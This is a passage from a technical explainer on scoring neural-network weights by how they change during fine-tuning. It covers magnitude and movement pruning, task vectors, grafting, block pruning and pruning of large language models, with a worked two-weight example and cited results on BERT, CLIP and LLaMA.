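# Scoring weights by their movement during fine-tuning

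## What does fine-tuning change, and what is a weight score?

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network that has already learned from a large body of general data. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the network performs a particular task or behaves in a particular way, such as declining harmful requests. Several methods give each weight a score based on how it moved during fine-tuning. Engineers use these scores to compress a network by deleting the lowest-scoring weights, and researchers use them to look for the part of a network that holds a new skill or the effects of safety training. A score that works well for compression may not work well for locating a skill.

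### One step of gradient descent

A network transforms its input layer by layer. A simple layer has a weight matrix, a table of numbers with one row per output and one column per input. To compute an output, the layer multiplies each input by the matching weight in that output's row and adds up the products. Most layers then apply a non-linear function, such as replacing negative results with zero. Large language models contain billions of weights, but an example with two is enough to show what training does.

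Suppose a layer has inputs x1 and x2 and a single output, w1·x1 + w2·x2. Earlier training set its weights to w1 = 2.0 and w2 = 0.1. A new task has two examples, in which the inputs (1, 1) should give 2.5 and the inputs (1, −1) should give 1.5. The layer gives 2.1 and 1.9 instead.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Here it is half the squared error, averaged over the examples, which comes to 0.08. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. For this loss, each entry is the average of the error times that weight's input. The errors are −0.4 for the inputs (1, 1) and +0.4 for (1, −1). For w2 the average is (−0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × −1) / 2 = −0.4, so increasing w2 slightly would lower the loss. For w1, whose input is 1 both times, the two errors cancel and the gradient is 0.

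Gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a number the engineer picks to control the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.5, w2 goes from 0.1 to 0.3 while w1 stays at 2.0, and the loss falls from 0.08 to 0.02. Further steps take w2 to 0.4, then 0.45, and on towards 0.5, where the loss is zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ways to thin out networks, describes stochastic gradient descent as the most common scheme in practice. It repeats this step many times, computing the gradient each time from different training examples.

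### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a network learns from a huge and mostly unlabelled collection of text or images. The resulting network is a common starting point for many tasks. Fine-tuning continues the optimization on a smaller, task-specific set of examples. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 109 million weights that Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning took between 234 and 36,816 steps on the tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. These low step counts suggest that no weight moves far, though many weights may still change, because one step can alter all of them.

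Radiya-Dixit and Wang measured how far fine-tuning moved BERT's attention matrices, using a distance based on the absolute differences between weights. The distance was between 0.1 and 3.3, depending on the task. By comparison, two independent random initializations of the same matrices are 16.7 to 20.0 apart, and a random initialization is about 41 from the pre-trained weights. The distance was smallest for the task with the fewest fine-tuning steps and largest for the task with the most.

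The results are similar for later models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that the distance between the pre-trained weights of BLOOM-560m and Pythia-2.8b and those of their fine-tuned descendants is no more than 8% of the norm, or overall size, of the pre-trained weights. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently high cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, between original and fine-tuned weights in the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 families. The paper takes this as a hint that fine-tuning modifies only a small subset of the representation space. High similarity isn't enough to establish that, because it would be just as high if every weight had shifted by a tiny amount.

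### Importance scores, masks and magnitude pruning

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero, usually to save memory or computation. To choose them, one needs an importance score, a number for each weight that ranks it against the others. Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, write the scores as a matrix S of the same shape as the weight matrix W. From S they derive a mask M, again of the same shape, which holds a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to drop. The pruned layer then computes

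a = (W ⊙ M) x

where x is the input and ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry. The usual rule puts a 1 wherever the score is among the top v percent. The remaining weights, meaning the share that pruning does not set to zero, are then v percent of the total.

Magnitude pruning, the simplest case, scores each weight by its absolute value, so −2.0 and 2.0 rank equally and both outrank 0.1. The rationale is that a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, at least when the inputs are of comparable size.

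Magnitude is a fairly good guide to which weights a pre-trained model can do without. In *Compressing BERT*, Gordon, Duh and Andrews (2020) removed the smallest 40% of BERT's weights, trained the model further to help it recover, and then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. Average accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 87.2% without pruning. When they removed 40% of the weights at random instead, the average was 81.2%.

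Magnitude is a problematic score when it is supposed to reflect the new task, because fine-tuning barely changes how the weights rank. Gordon and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would enlarge the weights that matter for the task and shrink the others, so that pruning afterward would remove less useful weights. They ranked the weights by magnitude before and after fine-tuning, and found that a weight's position shifted on average by 0.8% to 4.1% of the length of the ranking, depending on the task and the learning rate. The large weights shifted least. Fine-tuning changed fewer than 6% of the pruning decisions, and longer training hardly helped, since the ranking settled again within one pass through the data. Pruning after fine-tuning didn't improve accuracy either. With 20% of the weights remaining, it reached 79.5% on average, against 81.1% for models pruned during pre-training.

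Sanh and colleagues concluded that one can tell with high confidence, before fine-tuning starts, which weights magnitude pruning will remove. (Their alternative, movement pruning, scores a weight by adding up products of its value and its gradient during training.) The two-weight layer is an extreme example. If the mask can keep only one weight, it is (1, 0) both before fine-tuning, when the magnitudes are 2.0 and 0.1, and afterwards, when they are 2.0 and 0.5. It removes the only weight that fine-tuning changed.

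### Task vectors, and three ways to edit a model

We can remove the pre-trained values by subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights, entry by entry. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call the result a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. In the small example, it is (2.0, 0.5) − (2.0, 0.1) = (0, 0.4). Adding the task vector to the pre-trained weights restores the fine-tuned model exactly.

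Ilharco and colleagues also showed that the vector as a whole is specific to its task. They subtracted task vectors from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In the largest version, average accuracy on the corresponding image tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector with the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer lowered accuracy on the target tasks by about four points, so the direction in which the weights move matters as well as the distance. The experiment doesn't show which entries of the vector are responsible for the effect.

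To find out, one has to select some weights and edit them. Zeroing sets the selected weights to zero, as pruning does. Reverting starts from the fine-tuned model and puts the selected weights back to their pre-trained values. Grafting starts from the pre-trained model and copies in the fine-tuned values of the selected weights alone. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, define it with a mask m of zeros and ones:

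grafted weight = m × fine-tuned value + (1 − m) × pre-trained value

Applied to the two-weight layer, the edits give the following.

| Model | w1 | w2 | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Zero w1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Zero w2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.125 |
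| Revert w1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Revert w2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Graft w1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Graft w2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Reverting w1 produces the same model as grafting w2, and in general, reverting one set of weights is the same as grafting all the others. Zeroing w2 is different because it removes both the 0.4 that fine-tuning added and the 0.1 that was there before, and the loss ends up higher than it was before fine-tuning.

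In real networks the gap is much wider. Panigrahi and colleagues looked for masks that would preserve a fine-tuned skill when every weight outside the mask was set to zero. Without retraining, even masks that kept 90% of the weights captured none of the skill, whereas grafting succeeded with tiny fractions of the weights. Setting a large weight to zero also moves it much further than fine-tuning usually does, and can itself teach the model a task. Radiya-Dixit and Wang held BERT's pre-trained weights fixed and trained only a mask over them, and the model learned the GLUE tasks with little loss of performance when the mask set anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights to zero.

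### Weights that the model needs, and changes that taught it the task

The weight w1 in the table shows why the choice of edit matters. Zeroing it is by far the most damaging edit there, raising the loss from 0 to 2.0, while reverting it has no effect because fine-tuning did not change its value. The fine-tuned model therefore depends on w1 for the task, even though w1 stores nothing learned during fine-tuning. Zeroing w2 does comparatively little damage, but its change from 0.1 to 0.5 accounts for all of the improvement from fine-tuning.

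An importance score can therefore rank weights by how much the finished model needs them or by how much their changes contributed to learning the task. The first ranking matters for making a model smaller, and zeroing weights is the natural way to test it. Reverting and grafting test the second. Weight magnitude is a score of the first kind, though an imperfect one, and the size of an entry in the task vector is a score of the second kind. A good result on one kind of test is no evidence that a score would do well on the other.

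Large models contain weights like w1. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) studied "super weights", single parameters whose removal can severely degrade a language model. Zeroing them in the open model OLMo-1B multiplied its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3,663. They then trained the model on a set of science questions with LoRA, a method that learns a compact update to certain weight matrices. Accuracy rose from about 61% to about 67% with the super weights unchanged, so the model learned the task without changing weights it depends on.

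Subramanian and colleagues also trained only the largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and accuracy collapsed to 25%, the same as guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer gave 64%. Most of the 8,192 largest weights can hardly be super weights in the strict sense, because only nine positions produced the largest activation spikes in every one of 1,000 text samples. The collapse is therefore mainly evidence about large weights rather than super weights. Size also did not reliably identify indispensable weights. In five other models, zeroing the weights selected by a magnitude ranking made no measurable difference.

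A weight can also change a lot without contributing to the task, so the size of a change is at best a clue to its usefulness. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models to answer factual questions from memory, then reverted the weights that had changed most. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without harm, and in some cases accuracy improved by more than 10%. The models had done up to 14% worse after training on 1,920 examples than on 240, so some of the changes they reversed were probably damage.

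Reverting and grafting can disagree about the same weights. Suppose the earlier pre-trained layer (2.0, 0.1) is fine-tuned on one example, with inputs (1, 1) and target 2.5, and an output counts as correct if it exceeds 2.2. Both weights now have the same gradient, so training raises each by 0.2, to (2.2, 0.3). Reverting either weight gives an output of 2.3, which is still correct, so both changes look dispensable. Grafting either weight alone also gives 2.3, so each change looks sufficient.

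Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, found this pattern in CLIP. Fine-tuning on synthetic financial charts raised the model's accuracy from 13.6% to 98.5%. Reverting the changes to the attention layers' value and output matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, did not lower accuracy. Yet keeping only those changes and reverting everything else, which is equivalent to grafting, still recovered 81% of the gain. Keeping only the changes to the feed-forward layers, the other main component, recovered 99%. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so the changes overlap in what they achieve, and a researcher who ran only the reverting test would have wrongly concluded that the attention changes did nothing. The overlap depends on the task. On a set of aircraft photographs, reverting the attention changes lowered accuracy by 6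 points, and keeping only those changes recovered 43% of the gain.

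## How does movement pruning score weights, and how well does it prune?

Movement pruning chooses which weights to remove during fine-tuning. Magnitude pruning can also run during fine-tuning, but it mostly removes weights that were small to begin with. Sanh and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the new task, so theirs rises when training pushes a weight away from zero and falls when training pushes it towards zero. A large weight can therefore be removed and a small one kept.

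### The training loop

Movement pruning trains the score matrix S alongside the weight matrix W. All scores start at zero in Microsoft's *nni.compression.pruning.movement_pruner*, a public implementation of the method. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Rank the scores and build the mask M from the top v percent.
2. Run a batch of examples through the masked network, so that only the top-scoring weights contribute to the outputs.
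3. Compute the loss, and from it a gradient for the weights and for the scores.
4. Update the weights and the scores, and lower v if the schedule requires it.

The third step runs into a difficulty. The mask depends on the scores only through their ranking, and a tiny change in one score almost never alters the ranking. The exact gradient of the loss with respect to a score is therefore zero wherever it exists, and gradient descent would leave the scores at their starting values forever. Sanh and colleagues get around this with the straight-through estimator, a device that Bengio and colleagues described in 2013. In the backward pass, it ignores the ranking and treats each mask entry as though it were the score itself. By the chain rule, the score's gradient is then

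gradient of S_ij = (∂L/∂a_i) · W_ij · x_j

where L is the loss, x_j is the layer's input j, and ∂L/∂a_i is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's output a_i.

For a weight that the mask keeps, (∂L/∂a_i) · x_j is the weight's own gradient. The gradient of the score is thus the weight's value times the weight's gradient. Gradient descent subtracts it at every step, so after T steps the score is

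S_ij = −α · Σ_t W_ij(t) · G_ij(t)

where G_ij(t) is the weight's gradient at step t and α is the learning rate for the scores. Up to the constant α, this is the movement score. If a positive weight has a negative gradient, gradient descent increases the weight, and the product adds to the score. A negative weight with a positive gradient moves further below zero, and its score rises too. In the two other cases the weight moves towards zero and its score falls.

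A weight outside the mask continues to gain or lose score, although it has no effect on the output. For such a weight, G_ij is the gradient it would have if it were not masked. A weight pruned by mistake early on can therefore return to the top v percent. In practice, the score is often not exactly the sum above. Microsoft, for example, updates the scores with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient.

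The share of remaining weights falls along a cubic curve. After a warm-up period at the starting value v_i, it follows

v = v_f + (v_i − v_f) · (1 − p)³

where v_f is the final share and p runs from 0 to 1 over the pruning period. Going from 100% to 10%, the network has 48% of its weights left after a quarter of the period and 21% after half of it. Most of the removal therefore happens early, and the last few percent go slowly. A cool-down period at the final share follows, which Sanh and colleagues found to help most when few weights remain. The scores can still swap weights in and out of the mask during the cool-down.

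### A worked example

The two-weight layer from the previous section shows which weights score highly and how a pruned weight can return. Its weights start at (2.0, 0.1), and the target outputs for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2.5 and 1.5. The learning rate is 0.5 for the weights and 1 for the scores. The mask keeps both weights for two steps and only one after that.

In the first step, the gradients of w1 and w2 are 0 and −0.4. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0 × 2.0 = 0 and −0.4 × 0.1 = −0.04. Subtracting these products changes the scores from (0, 0) to (0, 0.04), while w2 rises to 0.3. In the second step, the gradient of w2 is −0.2, so the product is −0.2 × 0.3 = −0.06 and the score of w2 rises to 0.10.

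The mask must now drop one weight, and it drops w1, which has not moved and has a score of 0. The layer then outputs 0.4 and −0.4, with errors of −2.1 and −1.9. The straight-through estimator computes the gradient for w1's score as the average of error times weight times input: (−2.1 × 2.0 − 1.9 × 2.0) / 2 = −4.0. The score rises to 4.0, and w1 replaces w2 in the mask.

| Step | Mask during the step | Loss | Weights after the step | Scores after the step |
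|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.08 | (2.0, 0.3) | (0, 0.04) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.02 | (2.0, 0.4) | (0, 0.10) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 2.005 | (2.0, 0.45) | (4.0, 0.14) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 0.125 | (2.0, 0.45) | (4.0, 0.365) |

By step 4, w1 has a much higher score than the other weight, although its value has stayed at 2.0. A masked weight's score reflects how much the loss would fall if the weight were restored. The score can change without the weight moving, so the name "movement pruning" fits only the weights that the mask keeps.

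### The soft version and L0 regularization

In the version above, the engineer fixes the number of remaining weights. Sanh and colleagues also tried a soft version, which keeps every weight whose score exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Nothing in that rule forces the network to become sparse, so they added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · Σ σ(S_ij)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes every score down a little at each step. At a score of 0, the slope of the sigmoid is 1/4, so the push is λ/4 times the learning rate. The score avoids falling only if the task loss pushes it up at least as fast. A larger λ leaves fewer weights. Since all layers share one threshold, training also determines how many weights each layer keeps.

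A close relative is L0 regularization, a method that Louizos and colleagues proposed in 2017. The L0 norm of a network is the number of its non-zero weights, and the method adds the expected value of that number to the loss. It draws each mask entry at random at every step, from a distribution that can give exactly 0, exactly 1 or something in between. The score shifts the distribution towards one end or the other. Because the mask entry changes smoothly with the score over part of its range, the method needs no straight-through estimator. Its score gradient is

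(∂L/∂a_i) · W_ij · x_j · f(S_ij)

which is the movement pruning formula with an extra factor f. That factor is zero whenever the random draw lands on exactly 0 or exactly 1, and the task loss then teaches the score nothing on that step. Movement pruning updates all scores at every step and involves no random draws. Apart from this the two methods accumulate much the same quantity, and Sanh and colleagues count L0 regularization as another movement-based method.

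### Does swapping weights lower the loss?

The straight-through estimator only approximates the true gradient, so following it is not guaranteed to improve the network. In an appendix, Sanh and colleagues argue that it does if the loss is smooth and the learning rate of the weights is small. They adapt the argument from work by Ramanujan and colleagues on networks with fixed weights.

Suppose that the mask has room for one weight. At step t it holds weight A, and at step t + 1 weight B overtakes A and replaces it. B had the lower score before and has the higher score now, so B's score must have grown by at least as much as A's. Each score grows by −α times the product of ∂L/∂a, the weight and its input. It follows that

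(∂L/∂a_B) · W_B · x_B ≤ (∂L/∂a_A) · W_A · x_A

The swap adds W_B · x_B to one output and subtracts W_A · x_A from the same output or another. To first order, treating the loss as linear over this change, the loss changes by the left side of this inequality minus the right side. That difference is zero or negative, so the loss doesn't rise. B's value has no further effect, because B was outside the mask at step t and received no update. The same reasoning applies to several swaps at once and to the threshold mask of the soft version.

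The argument's weak point is its linear, first-order estimate of how a swap changes the loss. A small learning rate keeps the weights nearly constant from one step to the next, but a swap removes one weight's entire contribution and inserts another's, which can be a large change however small the learning rate is. In the two-weight layer, the swap after step 3 is estimated to lower the loss by 3.96 but lowers it by only 1.88. If training continues with the mask at (1, 0), the score of w2 grows by 0.225 per step and overtakes w1's score of 4.0 after 18 steps. The resulting swap is estimated to lower the loss by 0.225, but it raises the loss from 0.125 to 2.0. In a network with millions of weights, a single swap usually has a much smaller effect, so the linear approximation is more accurate. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect movement pruning to work but does not prove that it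 converges.

The argument depends on the sign of the score. Some earlier methods rank weights by the absolute value of a gradient-based score, so that −4 counts as much as 4. Sanh and colleagues show the problem with a mask that keeps only weights whose scores are below some negative threshold, since an absolute ranking also treats these weights as important. B then replaces A because B's score has fallen further. This reverses the inequality, so to first order the swap raises the loss. The example rules out a general guarantee for absolute scores, though they may still do well in practice.

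### Results on BERT

Sanh and colleagues tested the methods on BERT-base using three English tasks. They applied pruning to the roughly 84 million weights in its main layers and kept its word embeddings frozen. In SQuAD, the model marks the passage in a text that answers a question, and the F1 score measures its overlap with the correct passage, out of 100. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions mean the same. On each task, they trained the model for the same number of steps with every method, between 6 and 10 passes through the data. The magnitude baseline was strong because it also pruned gradually and could restore pruned weights.

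| Task and measure | Remaining weights | Magnitude | L0 | Movement | Soft movement | Unpruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, F1 | 10% | 78.5 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 88.1 |
| SQuAD, F1 | 3% | 54.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 10% | 77.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 84.5 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 3% | 68.9 | 75.1 | 76.1 | 79.0 | 84.5 |
| QQP, accuracy | 10% | 78.8 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 91.4 |
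| QQP, accuracy | 3% | 72.1 | 86.5 | 85.6 | 89.3 | 91.4 |

With 3% of the weights remaining, soft movement pruning beats magnitude pruning by 25 points on SQuAD and by 10 on MNLI. All the other methods also beat magnitude pruning by much of that margin. L0 regularization is close behind hard movement pruning, and slightly ahead of it in QQP accuracy at 3%. The evidence therefore supports learning scores from gradients during fine-tuning more strongly than it supports movement pruning's particular formula.

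Sanh and colleagues then added distillation, which trains the pruned model to imitate the output probabilities of an unpruned, fine-tuned one as well. Soft movement pruning's F1 score on SQuAD rose to 84.9 with 10% of the weights kept and to 82.3 with 3%. With about 5% of the weights, it reached 95% of BERT's unpruned performance on SQuAD and MNLI. They report that distillation improves every method, but in their QQP results soft movement pruning's scores fell slightly, from 90.5% to 90.2% with 10% of the weights and from 89.3% to 89.1% with 3%.

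The ranking reverses when more than 70% of the weights remain. Magnitude pruning then beats all the other methods and loses little or nothing compared with the unpruned model, while movement pruning already loses accuracy. One NeurIPS reviewer of Sanh and colleagues' paper pointed out that it did not explain this, and asked whether the score was unsuitable for light pruning. A second reviewer wanted more analysis of that range. The published version still does not explain the reversal.

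The formula suggests why movement pruning does worse than magnitude pruning when few weights are removed. Light pruning removes only the lowest-ranked weights. Under magnitude pruning these are the weights closest to zero, and removing them changes the outputs very little. Under movement pruning they are the weights with the most negative scores. Because the score multiplies the gradient by the weight's value, a large weight that shrinks slightly can score below a tiny one. With equal gradients of 0.1, a weight of 2.0 loses 0.2 points of score in a step and a weight of 0.01 loses 0.001. Movement pruning then removes the weight of 2.0 first, which changes the output far more. The weight's score may recover afterwards, as that of w1 did, but until then the network has to train without it. When only a few percent of the weights can stay, both methods have long since removed the near-zero weights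 and must choose which larger ones the task can spare. Sanh and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Which weights remain

After magnitude pruning, the remaining weights in a matrix form two clusters, one positive and one negative, with an empty gap around zero. Movement pruning leaves a smoother distribution that covers the whole range except for values very close to zero.

Sanh and colleagues also plotted each weight against its movement score, and the points form a V. Weights near zero have low scores, and those with high scores are well away from zero on either side. But many weights of large magnitude also have low scores and are pruned. The V comes partly from the formula, which multiplies each gradient by the weight, so a weight that stays near zero can't get a high score however large its gradients are. Movement pruning therefore depends partly on magnitude.

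The top v percent of weights can come from each matrix separately or from the whole network. The choice made little difference except when only 3% of weights remained, where ranking across the whole network raised movement pruning's F1 on SQuAD by 2.3 points. When Sanh and colleagues ranked globally and kept 10% of weights, movement pruning and L0 regularization retained a large part of their weights in the lowest layers and pruned the highest layers heavily. Magnitude pruning removed about the same share from each layer.

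Because pruning zeroes weights, the mask also has to preserve abilities from pre-training. Each higher layer works on the output of the layers below it, so damage to the low layers affects everything above them. For that reason alone, one would expect the remaining weights to be concentrated in the low layers, wherever fine-tuning made its useful changes. The concentration therefore doesn't show where BERT stores question answering.

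### Pruning in blocks

A matrix with 97% zeros takes little space to store, but ordinary hardware still multiplies by the zeros, so it runs almost no faster. To make pruned models faster, *Block Pruning For Faster Transformers* (Lagunas, Charlaix and colleagues, 2021) gives each block of weights a single score, so the whole block is kept or removed together. The gradient of that score is the sum of the weight-gradient products in the block. The method builds on soft movement pruning and combines it with distillation.

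The main method in "Block Pruning for Faster Transformers" divides the attention matrices into squares of 32 by 32 weights and scores each square as a unit. In the feed-forward layers, it scores entire rows and columns. Removing a full row or column leaves a smaller matrix without gaps, which any hardware can process quickly. On SQuAD, one pruned model was 2.4 times as fast as BERT-base and 74% smaller, with a loss of about 1% in F1. Training took 20 passes through the data instead of the usual 2, or about 12 hours instead of 45 minutes.

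Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, and BERT-base has 144 of them. The method used by Lagunas and colleagues emptied whole heads, although it had no information about where one head ends and the next begins. On SST-2, a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, pruning only the attention layers in 32-by-32 blocks left 54 heads with any weights. Scoring rows and columns left 86, even though it removed more weights in total, and accuracy was slightly lower (90.6%, compared with 91.1% for blocks and 92.7% for the unpruned model). Scoring whole heads directly gave the fastest models but reduced accuracy more, perhaps because gradual removal gives the rest of the network more time to adjust.

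The approach also worked on larger models and on text generation. BERT-large, with 18% of its weights remaining, reached an F1 of 90.2 on SQuAD and was faster than the unpruned BERT-base, which reaches 88.5. Lagunas and colleagues also pruned BART-large, a model of about 400 million weights, for summarizing news articles. They removed over two thirds of the weights in the half that generates text, which made generation 1.4 times as fast and lowered the quality score by about two points.

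### Frozen weights and the search for gender bias

If a mask trained on some objective removes a whole head, that head may have contained whatever the objective works against. Joniak and Aizawa (2022), in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, used this idea to look for gender stereotypes in BERT-base. Their objective penalized overlap between the model's internal representations of gendered words such as "woman" and of stereotyped words such as "nurse", with a second term that kept the representations close to the original ones.

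The weights were frozen and only the scores were trained, so no weight moved. Each score is still a sum accumulated over training, but the weight in that sum is constant. The result is a learned mask over a fixed network. Unlike scores from ordinary fine-tuning, the mask doesn't show which weights training would have changed.

With square blocks, the method emptied at most 8 of the 144 heads. Joniak and Aizawa suspected this was because the weights were frozen, but when they repeated the run with the smallest blocks and let the weights train, it emptied none. They concluded that the bias may be spread over many heads. When they scored whole heads instead, the mask removed between 58 and 93, mostly in the intermediate layers, so they applied the same objective to layers 1 to 4 (counting from 0) in ordinary fine-tuning without pruning. The better of two variants scored 53.5 on a test where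 50 means no preference for stereotypes and the original model scores 62.8. The same variant scored 56.9 when applied to all layers.

This last experiment is better evidence than the masks, because the masks also did a lot of damage. Block pruning lowered the stereotype score to between 49 and 56, but it also lowered the average GLUE score from 79.3 to between 62 and 68. The score on CoLA, which tests whether the model recognizes grammatical sentences, fell from 58.6 to between 0 and 15.5. A model that chooses at random also scores 50 on the stereotype test, so part of the apparent improvement may be lost language ability. Joniak and Aizawa report no comparison with a randomly chosen set of weights of the same size and spread over layers, so it is hard to tell whether the deleted heads had more to do with gender than any others. Even the experiment without pruning used only one random seed,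 and GLUE fell there too, to 74.7.

### Longer training, curvature and large decoders

Movement pruning can perform better than some of the 2020 figures suggest. When Lagunas and colleagues reran the original method with distillation and better training settings, it reached an F1 of 87.5 on SQuAD with 6% of the weights remaining, compared with the 84.9 that Sanh and colleagues had reached with 10%. Some of the less heavily pruned models were slightly more accurate than unpruned BERT.

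Other methods have since outperformed it. Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, scored weights by the curvature of the loss, which determines how steeply the loss rises near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero. Their method estimates how much the loss would rise if a weight were set to zero and the other weights adjusted to compensate. It then removes the weights with the smallest estimates and makes the adjustments. On SQuAD, with 10 passes through the data and distillation, it reached 88.0 with 10% of the weights left and 84.7 with 3%, against 84.9 and 82.3 for soft movement pruning. With 30 passes, the gap at 10% shrank from about 3 points to 0.9 (88.3 against 87.4), so part of the original difference came from how fast the model recovers from pruning under each method.

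The same comparison weakens the case against magnitude. Kurtic and colleagues cite a 2021 result from Zafrir and colleagues, who pruned BERT by magnitude during pre-training and then fine-tuned the remaining weights. With 10% of its weights remaining, that model reached an F1 of 87.25 on SQuAD, about level with the longer run of soft movement pruning. The budgets differ, since pruning during pre-training needs far more data. Even so, the poor results for magnitude in 2020 apply to choosing weights during fine-tuning and don't show that magnitude is a poor score in general.

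Research on large language models has mostly used other pruning methods. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), this is because methods with learned masks, such as movement pruning, find better subnetworks but require fine-tuning, which is too expensive for large models.

Researchers turned to methods that run a small set of sample texts through the model and score its weights without any training. Wanda, one of the best known, multiplies a weight's magnitude by the size of its inputs.

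These methods work well only for moderate pruning, so recent work on heavier pruning uses gradients again. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) prunes LLaMA-2-7B, a text-generating model with 7 billion weights, in 32 stages along the same cubic curve as movement pruning. It keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small set of changes on top, which keeps memory needs low. Pruning to 10% took 1.66 hours on a single GPU, so computing time is a weaker objection than it used to be. The score is a weight's magnitude multiplied by its average absolute gradient since the previous stage. The paper also runs the procedure with two other scores and measures perplexity, where lower is better. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.47.

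| Score | 50% remaining | 30% remaining | 10% remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude × average absolute gradient | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |
| Magnitude only | 6.71 | 12.06 | 32.64 |
| Magnitude × absolute value of the average gradient | 9.31 | 17.55 | 33.22 |

As in 2020, magnitude is nearly as good as the gradient-based score when half of the weights stay, but far worse when only a tenth do. The pruning procedure matters more than the score, though. Pruning 90% of the weights by magnitude in a single step, without any training, gives a perplexity of about 48,000. Pruning gradually, with training between steps, lowers it to 32.64, and switching to the better score lowers it further to 20.98. Heavy pruning also does more damage here than it did to BERT on a single task. Even with the best scoring method, average accuracy on seven general tests fell from 60.2% to 38.8%.

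The third score in the table lets positive and negative gradients cancel before it takes the absolute value, and it does worst at every level. Movement pruning also lets gradients cancel, but it keeps the sign, which the argument about swaps depends on, so this result does not test it directly. The training text was also general web text, much like what the model had already learned from. Gradients on such text probably point in no consistent direction, so averaging them may leave mostly noise, whereas a new task would push some weights steadily one way. Each figure comes from a single run. Research from 2025 and 2026 appears to include no direct test of the signed movement score on a large decoder learning a new task.

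## What does the accumulated weight-gradient product measure?

Sanh and colleagues describe the movement score as an accumulator of movement. More precisely, a little algebra shows that in ordinary fine-tuning without a mask, the score accumulates growth in a weight's squared value, not the distance the weight has moved.

### From a sum of products to squared magnitude

Take plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η. Let w_t be a weight's value before step t, G_t its gradient, and d_t = −η · G_t the step it takes. Leaving out the constant α, the movement score is

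S = −Σ w_t · G_t = (1/η) · Σ w_t · d_t

Squaring the weight's new value gives

(w_t + d_t)² = w_t² + 2 · w_t · d_t + d_t²

Each product w_t · d_t is therefore half of the growth in the squared weight during that step, minus half of the squared step. When the steps are added up, all the intermediate squares cancel, and only the starting value w_0 and the final value w_T remain:

S = (w_T² − w_0² − Σ d_t²) / 2η

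In the first two training steps of the two-weight layer, before the mask dropped a weight, w2 went from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.5. The formula gives (0.16 − 0.01 − 0.04 − 0.01) / 1 = 0.10, the same score as the training loop.

The squared steps matter here because the steps are large. If w2 trained all the way to 0.5 without a mask, its square would grow by 0.24 and the squared steps would add up to 0.053, or 22% of the growth. With a learning rate of 0.05, many smaller steps cover the same distance, and their squares add up to only 0.004. For small steps, then,

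S ≈ (w_T² − w_0²) / 2η

Anyone who has the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning can compute this, with no record of the gradients.

The approximation is worst for weights that move back and forth. A weight that alternates between steps of +0.01 and −0.01 for 1,000 steps ends where it began, but its squared steps add up to 0.1 and its score is −0.05/η. With steps of 0.001, the score is only −0.0005/η. Common training settings also make the formula less accurate. If the learning rate falls during training, each step is divided by its own learning rate, so a late movement adds more to the score than an early one of the same size. Adam in effect gives every weight its own learning rate. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, moves them without contributing to the loss gradient.

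### Five weights

Writing τ for the weight's entry in the task vector, w_T is w_0 + τ, and the small-step formula becomes

S ≈ (w_0 · τ + τ²/2) / η

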